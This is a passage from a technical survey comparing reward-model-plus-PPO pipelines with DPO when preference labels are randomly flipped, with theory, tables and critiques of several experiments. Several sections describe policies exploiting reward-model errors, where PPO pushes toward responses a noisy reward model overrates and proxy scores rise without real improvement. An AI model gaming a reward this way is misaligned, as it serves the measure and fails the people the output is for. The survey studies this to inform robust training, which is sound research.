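| Reward model, best choice of k features | k log d / n | 0.0003 |
| Reward model, penalty on the size of the weights | √(k log d / n) | 0.019 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.001 |

The first estimator limits the number of nonzero weights directly, which usually takes too much computation to be practical. The second is efficient, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's in this example. The same is true wherever the theorem applies. Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can't beat d/n requires n to be at least about d², and with that much data the second estimator's rate is always larger than d/n. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only for the first estimator, and ordinary reward-model training uses neither.

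Their experiment is closer to practice. They trained reward models and DPO policies from the same GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. When data were scarce, the explicit reward model learned the preferences better than the DPO policy did, whether the labels marked the safer response or the better one overall.

Shi and colleagues also ask what happens with unlimited data when the networks are too limited to represent the right answer:

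| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both pipelines are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage pipeline is at least as good | Equal if the limits match, otherwise either can win |

When only the policy is limited, the two-stage pipeline learns the true reward and then picks the best policy the network can represent. DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may be a worse policy. When only the reward model is limited, the two-stage pipeline loses information that DPO would keep. This second case is plausible because developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. OpenAI, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. In small experiments, Shi and colleagues froze parts of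 the reward model or the policy, and the changes in which pipeline did better matched the table.

The model assumes that labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true reward, so they include ordinary disagreement but no label flips. If random flips at rate ε reduce the useful information in n labels to that in n(1−2ε)² unflipped labels, as in the linear analysis, then a 20% flip rate multiplies both the k log d/n and the d/n rates by 2.8.

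Label flips can also make preferences inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model. If 90% of labelers prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model gives A over C a log-odds of 4.39, twice the 2.20 for each step. After 20% of labels are flipped, each step has a log-odds of 1.05, but A over C has only 1.34, less than twice that, so no set of rewards fits all three comparisons exactly. By Azar and colleagues' result on finite minima, both pipelines still reach the same best fit if their networks can represent the same rewards. If one network is more limited than the other, the fits can differ, but the theory does not favor the explicit reward model in general.

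### Where the KL penalty applies

PPO measures the KL penalty on responses the policy generates, while DPO's loss depends only on the two responses in each preference pair. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The same is true of IPO. Both losses control the ratio between the two probabilities in a pair, but not how much probability the policy moves to responses outside the data.

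Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.4995 each and gives C, a meaningless response, 0.001. The dataset compares only A and B, and 74 of 100 labels favor A. DPO fits these labels with odds of 2.85 to 1 for A over B. A policy that produces A 74% of the time and B 26% has those odds, but so does one that produces C 90% of the time, A 7.4% and B 2.6%. The two policies have the same DPO loss, although the second has a KL divergence of 5.9 from the reference policy.

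The two-stage pipeline can rule out the second policy. The reference policy itself has a KL divergence of zero, so the policy that maximizes average reward − β × KL must have gained at least enough reward to pay for its own divergence. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the average reward can rise by at most 2R, and therefore

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R/β.

With R = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 2.

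Song and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two pipelines. They prove that if the reference policy gives some responses no probability, a DPO policy's implicit reward can be nearly correct on the data while its KL divergence is infinite. They also bound each policy's shortfall by a coverage term times the square root of the reward error. For DPO, the coverage term is the largest ratio of π to π₀ over all policies. For the two-stage pipeline, it is the largest ratio over only the policies within the KL limit, so it is never larger than DPO's and may be much smaller.

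Label noise would affect these bounds through the reward error, which Song and colleagues assume is the same size in both pipelines. Noise would therefore raise both bounds in the same proportion, as it does for linear models. The two-stage pipeline's advantage comes from constraining the policy and does not require the reward model to average out wrong labels.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage pipeline fails in the same example if the reward model can give C an unlimited score. They assume bounded scores because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during PPO. The resulting limit can still be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20, which allows a policy to always produce a response that the reference policy would produce about twice in a billion attempts. If wrong labels lead the reward model to overrate C, PPO will push the policy toward it. A DPO network also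 cannot set C's probability freely, because its features connect C to A and B.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarizes Song and colleagues' result as saying that PPO needs the data to cover only the best policy. That is stronger than their theorem, which requires good coverage of every policy within the KL limit. They conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak for coverage of a single policy to be enough.

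The hybrid method HyPO allows the penalty to be tested without a reward model. It trains on the DPO loss but also samples unlabeled responses from the policy and penalizes their divergence from the reference policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 with a KL divergence of 49, while DPO won 44.4% with a KL divergence of 69. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed similar gains, but HyPO's win rates were still below those of PPO.

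The added penalty would also weaken the effect of a memorized label. In the earlier example with one wrong label and β = 1, a penalty weight of 0.5 raises the better response's optimal probability from 0 to about 10%. Song and colleagues didn't test this effect, since they did not flip any labels. But with their method, developers can add the penalty to DPO without training a reward model.

### When the reference policy disagrees with the label

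Yang and colleagues' condition for equivalence, which also concerns this penalty, requires the reward to be large enough to overcome any preference the reference policy has for the rejected response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, they found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition at β = 0.1. The reward shifted the log-odds by only 0.20 on average, while the reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47.

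Their proof that DPO and the two-stage pipeline then diverge takes the best two-stage policy and shifts a little probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. This lowers the DPO loss, so the policy wasn't optimal for DPO. But the shift lowers the loss for any pair whose labels all favor the same response, whether or not the reference policy violates the condition. The proof that the pipelines agree when the condition holds instead assumes Bradley–Terry labels, some of which favor the worse response, and the shift raises the loss on those. With Bradley–Terry labels, the pipelines would also agree when the condition fails. The divergence in the proof therefore comes from treating each label as certain, and is the infinite optimum that Azar and colleagues described.

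Yang and colleagues also trained models from damaged reference policies. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs with their labels intact. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). CPO subtracts an extra margin inside the DPO loss, so the policy has to favor the chosen response more strongly before the loss becomes small. The experiment doesn't include a two-stage pipeline, so it can't show whether an explicit reward model would have worked better with the damaged references.

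For mislabeled pairs, the condition may have the opposite implication. A good reference policy will often disagree with a wrong label, so wrong labels are probably more common among the pairs that violate the condition. When the label is wrong, it is better if DPO reduces its loss without reversing the policy's preference. With a large enough margin, CPO guarantees that its optimal policy prefers the chosen response in every training pair, including the mislabeled ones. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that enforcing the preference data more strongly may amplify its biases.

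## Experiments that train both pipelines on the same flipped labels

Four teams have trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same randomly flipped labels, and their results conflict. In one experiment, DPO falls almost to chance while the reward model still ranks most pairs correctly. In another, DPO produces the better text. The teams measured different things, and only one directly compared DPO with a complete two-stage pipeline, including PPO.

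### Ranking held-out pairs

The best evidence for the buffering claim comes from Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024). They trained Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,066 preference pairs from Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels and tested on 654 other pairs with unchanged labels. The table gives their scores in percent.

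| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| IPO | 98.1 | 92.7 | 79.2 | 61.6 |
| Reward model, conservative loss | 96.2 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| DPO, conservative loss (cDPO) | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 65.6 |
| Reward model, unbiased loss | 95.9 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| DPO, unbiased loss (rDPO) | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |

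At a 40% flip rate, the reward model is 33 points ahead of DPO. The standard deviations are 0.8 points for the reward model and 2.6 for DPO, so variation between runs can't explain the gap.

The paper labels its reward-model rows PPO, but they give the reward model's ranking accuracy on the test pairs, not a policy's score. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the second stage, in which PPO trains the policy.

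The DPO rows are harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues describe them as the rate at which the policy's own responses win against the chosen ones, but they don't say who or what judged the responses. It would also be surprising for a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to beat the chosen ones more than 90% of the time. The numbers look more like ranking accuracy. In a table on the size of their validation set, every DPO score is a multiple of 1/656. The 654 test pairs make 163 batches of four and a last batch of two, and averaging ranking accuracy over those 164 batches always gives a multiple of 1/656. If this reading is right, the table uses the same measure for DPO and the reward models.

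With enough data, random flips don't change which response scores higher, so DPO's steep fall suggests that it averaged over very few labels. A model that ranked each test pair by copying the label of one similar training pair would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% at the four flip rates, even if the clean labels were a perfect guide. DPO did slightly better at the two lower rates and worse at the two higher ones. The reward model scored 90.2% at a 30% flip rate, which is about what a majority vote among nine such labels would give.

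The gap is unlikely to reflect a general weakness of DPO on this dataset, even in part. The experiment has no run without flips, but results with repaired labels provide indirect evidence. Kong and colleagues train a copy of the language model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels, then add the training pairs it is most confident about. They reverse the label of any pair in which this model gives the chosen response a much lower probability than the rejected one. After this repair at a 40% flip rate, DPO scored 94.9% and the reward model 93.2%, so DPO seems to rank pairs about as well as the reward model when most of the labels are right.

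The unbiased loss closes the gap without correcting any labels. At a 40% flip rate, DPO trained with this loss ranks 90.5% of pairs correctly (standard deviation 1.9 points), and the reward model ranks 90.6% correctly (standard deviation 5.3 points). The noisy labels evidently contained enough information for DPO to reach this accuracy, and the policy network could represent that information. This rules out the strongest version of the buffering claim, that only a separate reward model can average out the errors.

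The loss may matter so much because it changes how much weight each label gets. With the ordinary loss, the wrong labels can come to outweigh the more numerous right ones, and the network starts to memorize them. With the unbiased loss at a 40% flip rate, a wrong label has at most 1.5 times the weight of a right one. DPO's recovery under this loss suggests that memorization caused most of its decline.

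IPO's loss has a finite target, but IPO did not hold up much better than DPO, which suggests that the lack of a finite target was not the main reason DPO failed. IPO had the best score at a 10% flip rate but fell to 61.6% at 40%. SLiC, whose loss stops rewarding a larger margin once the margin reaches 1, fell to 58.6%. With a finite target, training still pushes the policy to reach that target on every pair, including the mislabeled ones.

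The correction doesn't always work. It helped phi-2, a smaller model, on Golden HH, where DPO fell from 93.2% to 55.0% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 40%, while rDPO fell from 96.5% to 84.6%. But on OASST1, a multilingual dataset of conversations with an assistant, the pairs were much harder for phi-2 to rank, and rDPO scored lower than DPO, with 64.0% against 66.9% at a 10% flip rate and 45.2% against 52.4% at 40%. Kong and colleagues trained no reward model on OASST1, so the 33-point advantage comes from one model and one dataset with unusually easy pairs.

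### The sentiment of generated reviews

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared the text that both pipelines generated and found the opposite order. The task was to write a positive continuation of a film review from its first 20 tokens. They started from GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, and had it write four continuations for each opening. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and labeled the more positive review as chosen, so the clean labels contained no errors or disagreement. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random.

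The training set had 10,000 pairs. The DPO policy and the reward model each trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data, and PPO then ran for one pass. The table gives the average true reward of the reviews that each final policy wrote.

| Pipeline | Clean labels | 40% flips | 40% flips, conservative loss | 40% flips, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
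| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Both pipelines get the same score when trained on clean labels, so the drops caused by flipping labels can be compared directly. Flipping lowers DPO's score by 0.11 and the two-stage pipeline's by 0.21. Training with the unbiased loss brings DPO back to its clean-label score but leaves the two-stage pipeline slightly below it.

The paper gives standard deviations of 0.32 for DPO and 0.41 for PPO. These describe the spread of individual reviews, not the uncertainty in the averages, so they don't show that the difference of 0.10 between the averages is noise. If nearly every review scores close to 0 or close to 1, averages of 0.88 for DPO and 0.78 for PPO imply standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.41, which match the reported values. So about 12% of the DPO policy's reviews were negative, compared with 22% of the PPO policy's.

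The spread doesn't measure how much the averages would change with a different random seed, and DPO's results during training suggest that they could change a lot. On flipped labels, its average reward was 0.93 at step 200, 0.72 at step 400 and 0.88 from step 600 on, while on clean labels it stayed at 0.99 throughout. If Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had stopped DPO at step 400, PPO would have scored higher, at 0.78 to DPO's 0.72.

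PPO may also have needed more than one pass. One pass was enough to reach 0.99 on clean labels, but a reward model trained on noisy labels gives smaller reward differences, so the KL penalty holds the policy back more strongly. The results with the conservative loss count against this explanation. That loss shrinks the differences further, because at a 40% flip rate it lowers the target from the observed share of 0.60 to 0.52. If small differences were the problem, PPO should have done worse with this loss, but PPO's average rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

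Compressed margins don't explain much of DPO's loss either. With 40% of labels flipped, a pair whose clean labels all agree has log-odds of 0.41. At the experiment's β of 0.1, the ideal policy still multiplies the odds of the better review by about 58, which turns even odds into a probability of 98%. DPO ended well short of this, so most of its loss probably came from the finite dataset and optimization.

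IPO scored 0.82 at the end of training, lower than ordinary DPO, and SLiC scored 0.90. A finite target gave little protection, as on Golden HH.

### Choosing the best of 20 responses

Wang and colleagues covered more settings, with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, and two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). GPT-5 judged the responses against those of the supervised fine-tuned model that preference training started from, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

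The fine-tuned model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This selection replaced PPO. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model and data | Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HH | Reward model | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama, HH | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama, TL;DR | Reward model | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
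| Llama, TL;DR | DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen, HH | Reward model | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, HH | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, TL;DR | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen, TL;DR | DPO | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the reward model lost 14.5 points on average and DPO lost 17.1. With 20% flipped, they lost 4.4 and 7.1. The reward model's advantage was far smaller than on Golden HH, and it reversed with Qwen on HH, where the reward model lost more than DPO at both flip rates. In that setting, at 40%, the responses it chose were worse than the fine-tuned model's ordinary output.

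Picking the best of 20 is also an easy test for a noisy reward model. It uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that label noise has compressed the differences between them. It also keeps the output close to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of at most log 20 − 19/20, or about 2.05. PPO can move much further and find responses that the reward model overrates. Some of the reward model's small advantage could therefore come from using best-of-20 selection instead of PPO.

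The difference between the two pipelines nearly disappears with corrected losses. With the unbiased loss, flipping 40% of the labels lowered performance by an average of 10.5 points for the reward model and 9.3 for DPO. With the loss that Wang and colleagues propose, the drops were 8.4 and 9.5 points. They tuned the settings of each competing method, so these figures don't depend on a single guess at the flip rate.

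IPO did better here than in the other two experiments. It lost 11.6 points on average at a 40% flip rate, less than ordinary DPO or the ordinary reward model. A finite target may therefore help in some settings, even though it failed on Golden HH.

Both datasets already contain wrong labels, so the first column includes some noise. With Llama on TL;DR and no added flips, the unbiased loss raised DPO's win rate from 72.2% to 85.9%. Some of that gain may come from correcting existing errors, but the loss also changes how training weights each pair, which could help even with perfect labels.

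Wang and colleagues also tested 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of mixed tasks, without flipping any labels. With Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model won 68.9% of comparisons and DPO won 65.4%, but with Qwen-3-8B, DPO led by 56.3% to 54.3%. Such a comparison can show which pipeline does better on public data, but measuring how much of the difference comes from wrong labels would require a second run at a different noise level. The same limit applies to any comparison of PPO and DPO that relies only on the errors already in a dataset.

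### A noisy reward model before and after PPO

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested both pipelines with Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how accurately the reward models ranked pairs and how often GPT-4 preferred the DPO policies' responses to the target responses from supervised fine-tuning. In the table, RewardBench is a test set of difficult comparisons unlike the training data, and the DPO scores count a tie as half a win. All figures are percentages.

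| Measure | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on HH-RLHF, held-out pairs | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Same reward model, RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Reward model trained on Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 86.0 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 71.0 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
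| DPO, summaries | 68.5 | 56.0 | 46.5 |

The paper also gives RewardBench scores for the UltraFeedback reward model at a 40% flip rate. They are identical in every category to those for the HH-RLHF model without flips, so they are probably a copying error, and the table omits them.

Ranking accuracy and win rates have different scales, so the points lost can't show which pipeline degraded more. But the results show that a reward model isn't reliably robust. The one trained on Skywork-Reward, which its creators filtered for quality, lost 23 points of accuracy at a 40% flip rate and ended about 10 points above chance. DPO's results vary just as widely. Its helpfulness score fell by 7.5 points and its summary score by 22, while its harmlessness score rose because it had more ties and fewer losses. With 300 prompts per comparison, differences of two or three points could easily be sampling error.

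The reward models ranked the responses correctly in many of the pairs with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model with 40% of the labels flipped, then took the 40% of training pairs on which it had the highest loss. Of these, 78% had flipped labels, compared with 40% in a random sample. A model that had memorized its labels would have a low loss on flipped pairs too. The 78% figure is more direct evidence of averaging than accuracy on new pairs is, but the team gives no matching figure for an ordinary DPO policy.

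PPO doesn't necessarily preserve this benefit. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran PPO with two reward models. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's win rate was 74.3% when the reward model was trained on clean labels and 48.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped. These win rates add up to more than 100%, so the two policies must have been compared with a common opponent rather than with each other. The drop of 25.6 points is much larger than the 7.5 points that DPO lost on helpfulness at a higher flip rate, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differ in other ways and the paper doesn't specify how the PPO win rates treat ties.

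Response quality, as measured by a larger reward model from the OpenAssistant project, kept improving when the policy was trained with the clean reward model. With the noisy one, quality declined late in training, and the policy ended further from the reference policy. Compressed rewards alone would have kept the policy closer to the reference, so the policy had probably begun producing responses that the noisy reward model overrated, and PPO pushed it further toward them.

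Zhang and colleagues' remedy improves results in both pipelines. They train two models side by side, each on the pairs to which the other assigns the lowest loss, which filters out many of the wrong labels. At a 40% flip rate, this raised the accuracy of the Skywork reward model from 60.6% to 69.4%. Applied to two DPO policies, it raised the summary score from 46.5% to 61.0% for one and 63.0% for the other.

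### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the teams measured the damage at different stages. The reward model's advantage was largest on Golden HH, where Kong and colleagues scored the reward model itself, and small when Wang and colleagues used it to choose among 20 responses. After PPO on IMDb, the two-stage pipeline did worse than DPO. This pattern would make sense if a reward model averages out many wrong labels but PPO then exploits the errors that remain. PPO favors high-scoring responses, which are more likely than ordinary ones to be overrated. A reward model that ranks 86% of ordinary pairs correctly could be much less accurate on the responses that PPO finds.

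The pattern comes from experiments with different models and datasets, though, and only the IMDb experiment ran both complete pipelines on the same flipped labels. Kong and colleagues don't report scores for text from their PPO policies, so it is unknown how much of their reward model's 33-point lead would have remained after PPO training.

Training settings differ even more than the measures. The learning rate determines how far each step moves the network, and a high rate can make the network memorize training data sooner or become unstable.

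| Experiment | Learning rate, reward model | Learning rate, DPO | DPO at a 40% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | Ranking close to chance |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | 0.000014 | 0.001 | Average reward between 0.72 and 0.93 during training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.000005 | 0.0000006 | 7.5 points lower on helpfulness, 22 points lower on summaries |

On IMDb, Kong and colleagues set DPO's learning rate to about 70 times that of the reward model, which could explain DPO's sudden dip at step 400. Zhang and colleagues used a lower learning rate for DPO than for the reward model, and their DPO policies kept most of their helpfulness. On Golden HH, Kong and colleagues used equal rates, but two different networks can memorize at different speeds even at the same rate. They also trained only adapters, small sets of added weights that usually need higher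 learning rates than full training. Their results could therefore reflect either a weakness of DPO or learning rates that suited the reward model better.

The true share of wrong labels also differs between the experiments. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 20% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are already wrong. If the existing rate is 25% and researchers flip 40% of all labels at random, some flips correct existing errors, and the total comes to 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 45%. By the 1/(1−2ε)² rule, offsetting 45% noise takes four times as many pairs as offsetting 40%.

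Wrong labels in the test set also lower the measured accuracy. If 25% of the HH-RLHF test labels are wrong independently of the model's mistakes, the observed fall from 68.1% to 60.0% corresponds to a fall in true accuracy from about 86% to 70%. The 70% is still well below the 86.3% that the reward model reached on Golden HH with 40% flips, even though HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, about 13 times as many. Existing errors affect both pipelines, so they can help explain why scores differ between datasets, but not why the reward model scores higher in one experiment and DPO in another.

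## Reward models trained on flipped labels, followed through to the policy

In the experiments that compared both pipelines, reward models looked more robust when researchers tested their rankings than when they used the models to train a policy with PPO. Other studies train reward models alone, on more datasets and at more flip rates. They show that flipped labels can damage a reward model in ways that matter for the policy but don't show up in its ranking accuracy.

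### Why accuracy holds up

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. They concluded that label flips have little effect until the flip rate reaches 30% to 40%. At a 30% flip rate, models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy.

That measure understates the loss because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means scoring 66.5%, a loss of 3.5 of the 20 points above chance. The worst result, 78.9% for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, would put such a model at about 55%. On all four datasets, the larger Llama2-7B kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

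Shen and colleagues found that flips moved the predicted preferences toward 50% but didn't reverse most of them, as the formula for random flips implies. On UltraFeedback, this shift made the predicted probabilities more accurate. The calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, so smaller margins don't always mean a worse reward model.

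Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both accuracy and margins on HH-RLHF, using 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. The reward models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu trained each for one pass at flip rates from 0% to 50%, with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

At a 10% flip rate, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its ranking changed on 11.3% of the test pairs. About 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly canceled out. Two models trained on clean labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the flipped labels don't account for all of these changes.

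The average reward margin fell much faster than accuracy. In curves Wu fitted to the results, it halves at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but Shen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In theory, if a model fits the noisy labels exactly, every margin should have at least halved by a flip rate of 25%, so Gemma's figure is also too high for such a model. Wu ran no tests between 30% and 50%, so the estimate for Gemma depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

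### Which labels are wrong

The damage from a given number of flips can vary greatly depending on which pairs are flipped. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, either on the pairs with the largest reward margins (clear pairs) or on those with the smallest (close pairs). In both networks, flipping the clear pairs left most of the average margin intact, while flipping the close pairs removed nearly all of it. DeBERTa's ranking changed on 23% of test pairs after flips on clear pairs, 40% after flips on close pairs, and 20% after random flips at the same rate.

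This result is surprising because the responses in a clear pair differ more, so a flipped label should push the network further in the wrong direction. A close pair's label gives little information about quality even when it is right. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. That may be true with clean labels, because the logistic loss gives little weight to clear pairs that the model already ranks correctly. But the same loss gives a large weight to a clear pair with a flipped label, so Wu's explanation is incomplete. The pattern probably isn't an accident of one training setup, because it appeared in both networks.

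If the result holds, random flips may understate the harm from real mistakes, which probably cluster on close pairs. Wu asked 50 people to choose between responses from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. On some trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, which suggests that many of their preferences were weak.

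Errors about the strength of a preference seem to matter much less than errors about its direction. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which labelers rate each pair on a seven-level scale with a tie in the middle. Their loss function trains the model to predict the level and fits the boundaries between levels. They then moved every label up or down by one level at random, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6% with the shifted labels and 84.3% with the original ones.

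They also replaced some labels with levels drawn at random. Three of the seven levels favor the better response, three favor the other and one is a tie. A random label therefore reverses the preference only 43% of the time, and replacing half the labels has roughly the effect of a 21% flip rate. RM-Bench, in the last column, tests whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle differences in content rather than style.

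| Random labels | Labels with the preference reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The decline is gradual until no real labels remain. Individual scores fluctuate, so small differences in the table mean little. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, for example, the model scored higher with three-quarters of the labels random (72.4%) than with half random (61.9%).

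### What the network knew beforehand

Some apparent robustness comes from what a network learned before it was trained on any preference labels. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary reward models with generative ones, which are language models that write an evaluation before giving a verdict. The ordinary model's best accuracy on RewardBench fell steadily as the flip rate rose to 20%, and was at chance when the flip rate was 50%.

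A generative model that compares two responses already ranked 81.4% of the pairs correctly before this training. With clean labels, it reached 86.5% after 160 steps. With 20% of labels flipped, it learned more slowly but reached 87.2%. With 50% flipped, which leaves no information in the labels, it fell to 53.0% within 32 steps. PaTaRM, a generative model that scores each response separately, also dropped at first but partly recovered. The labels can't have caused that recovery, which Jian and colleagues attribute partly to ranking ability that the model kept from earlier fine-tuning.

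The models the buffering claim is about don't have this head start. An ordinary reward model begins with an untrained output layer, and DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response. Both can draw on what the language model knows about text, but they have to use the noisy labels to learn which responses to score higher.

### From rankings to chosen responses

The simplest way to improve output with a reward model is to have it pick the best of N responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model trained on flipped labels pick from up to 64 of them, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. When a clean model did the picking, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was about zero at 50%.

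The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as N grew, even at a 50% flip rate. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. The rise is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 32, whatever the scores measure. Developers can't tell from a rising reward alone that the responses are improving. The clean reward model is also an imperfect judge, because any mistakes it learned from the original labels count as correct.

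A simple model shows how much a small loss of accuracy can cost. Suppose that the quality of responses and their scores both follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. The reward model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and best-of-N selection achieves a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect scorer would. The table applies this to DeBERTa, assuming that its accuracy at a 50% flip rate was exactly 50%.

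| Flip rate | Accuracy | Share of the perfect scorer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% | 52% |
| 10% | 66.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 45% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 39% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% |

At a 30% flip rate, accuracy is 4.5 points lower, but the policy loses about a quarter of its gain. That share doesn't depend on N, so in this model, label noise reduces the gain but never makes the output worse than a random choice.

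Real scores don't follow this model exactly, and a reward model's accuracy on a test set can be a poor guide to how well it selects responses. In experiments without label flips, Jian and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-8B beat PaTaRM on RewardBench, by 86.3% to 84.3%. But when both were used to choose among eight responses from a smaller model, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. With responses from GPT-4o-mini, the two reward models did about equally well.

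### What smaller rewards do to the policy

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, so smaller margins could weaken training even if every ranking were correct. If label noise multiplied all reward differences by the same number c, developers could offset this by multiplying β by c, without training the reward model again. In DPO, β is part of the loss that trains the policy, so the same correction normally requires another training run.

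Many reinforcement-learning setups make this repair automatically by normalizing rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by c also multiplies the average and the standard deviation by c, so the factor cancels.

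However, random flips shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, a true reward difference of 1 becomes 0.57, while a difference of 3 becomes 1.22, or 41% of its original size. The table shows how often the best policy for these rewards gives the better of two responses, if the reference policy gives each half the time.

| Labels and penalty | True difference of 1 | True difference of 3 |
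|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, β = 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 20% flips, β = 1 | 64% | 77% |
| 20% flips, β = 0.5 | 76% | 92% |
| 20% flips, β = 0.41 | 80% | 95% |

Lowering β far enough to restore the strong preference makes the policy follow the weak one too closely. This is a mild distortion, because the policy still favors the right response in both cases. Wang and colleagues, who proposed one of the corrected losses, give an exact formula for recovering a true difference from a noisy one:

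true difference = log[(e^Δ − a)/(1 − a e^Δ)], with a = ε/(1−ε),

where Δ is the noisy difference. Putting in Δ = 0.57 and ε = 0.20 gives back 1. But the formula needs two responses to compare, and the preference pairs are no longer there during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues therefore build the correction into the loss that trains the reward model.

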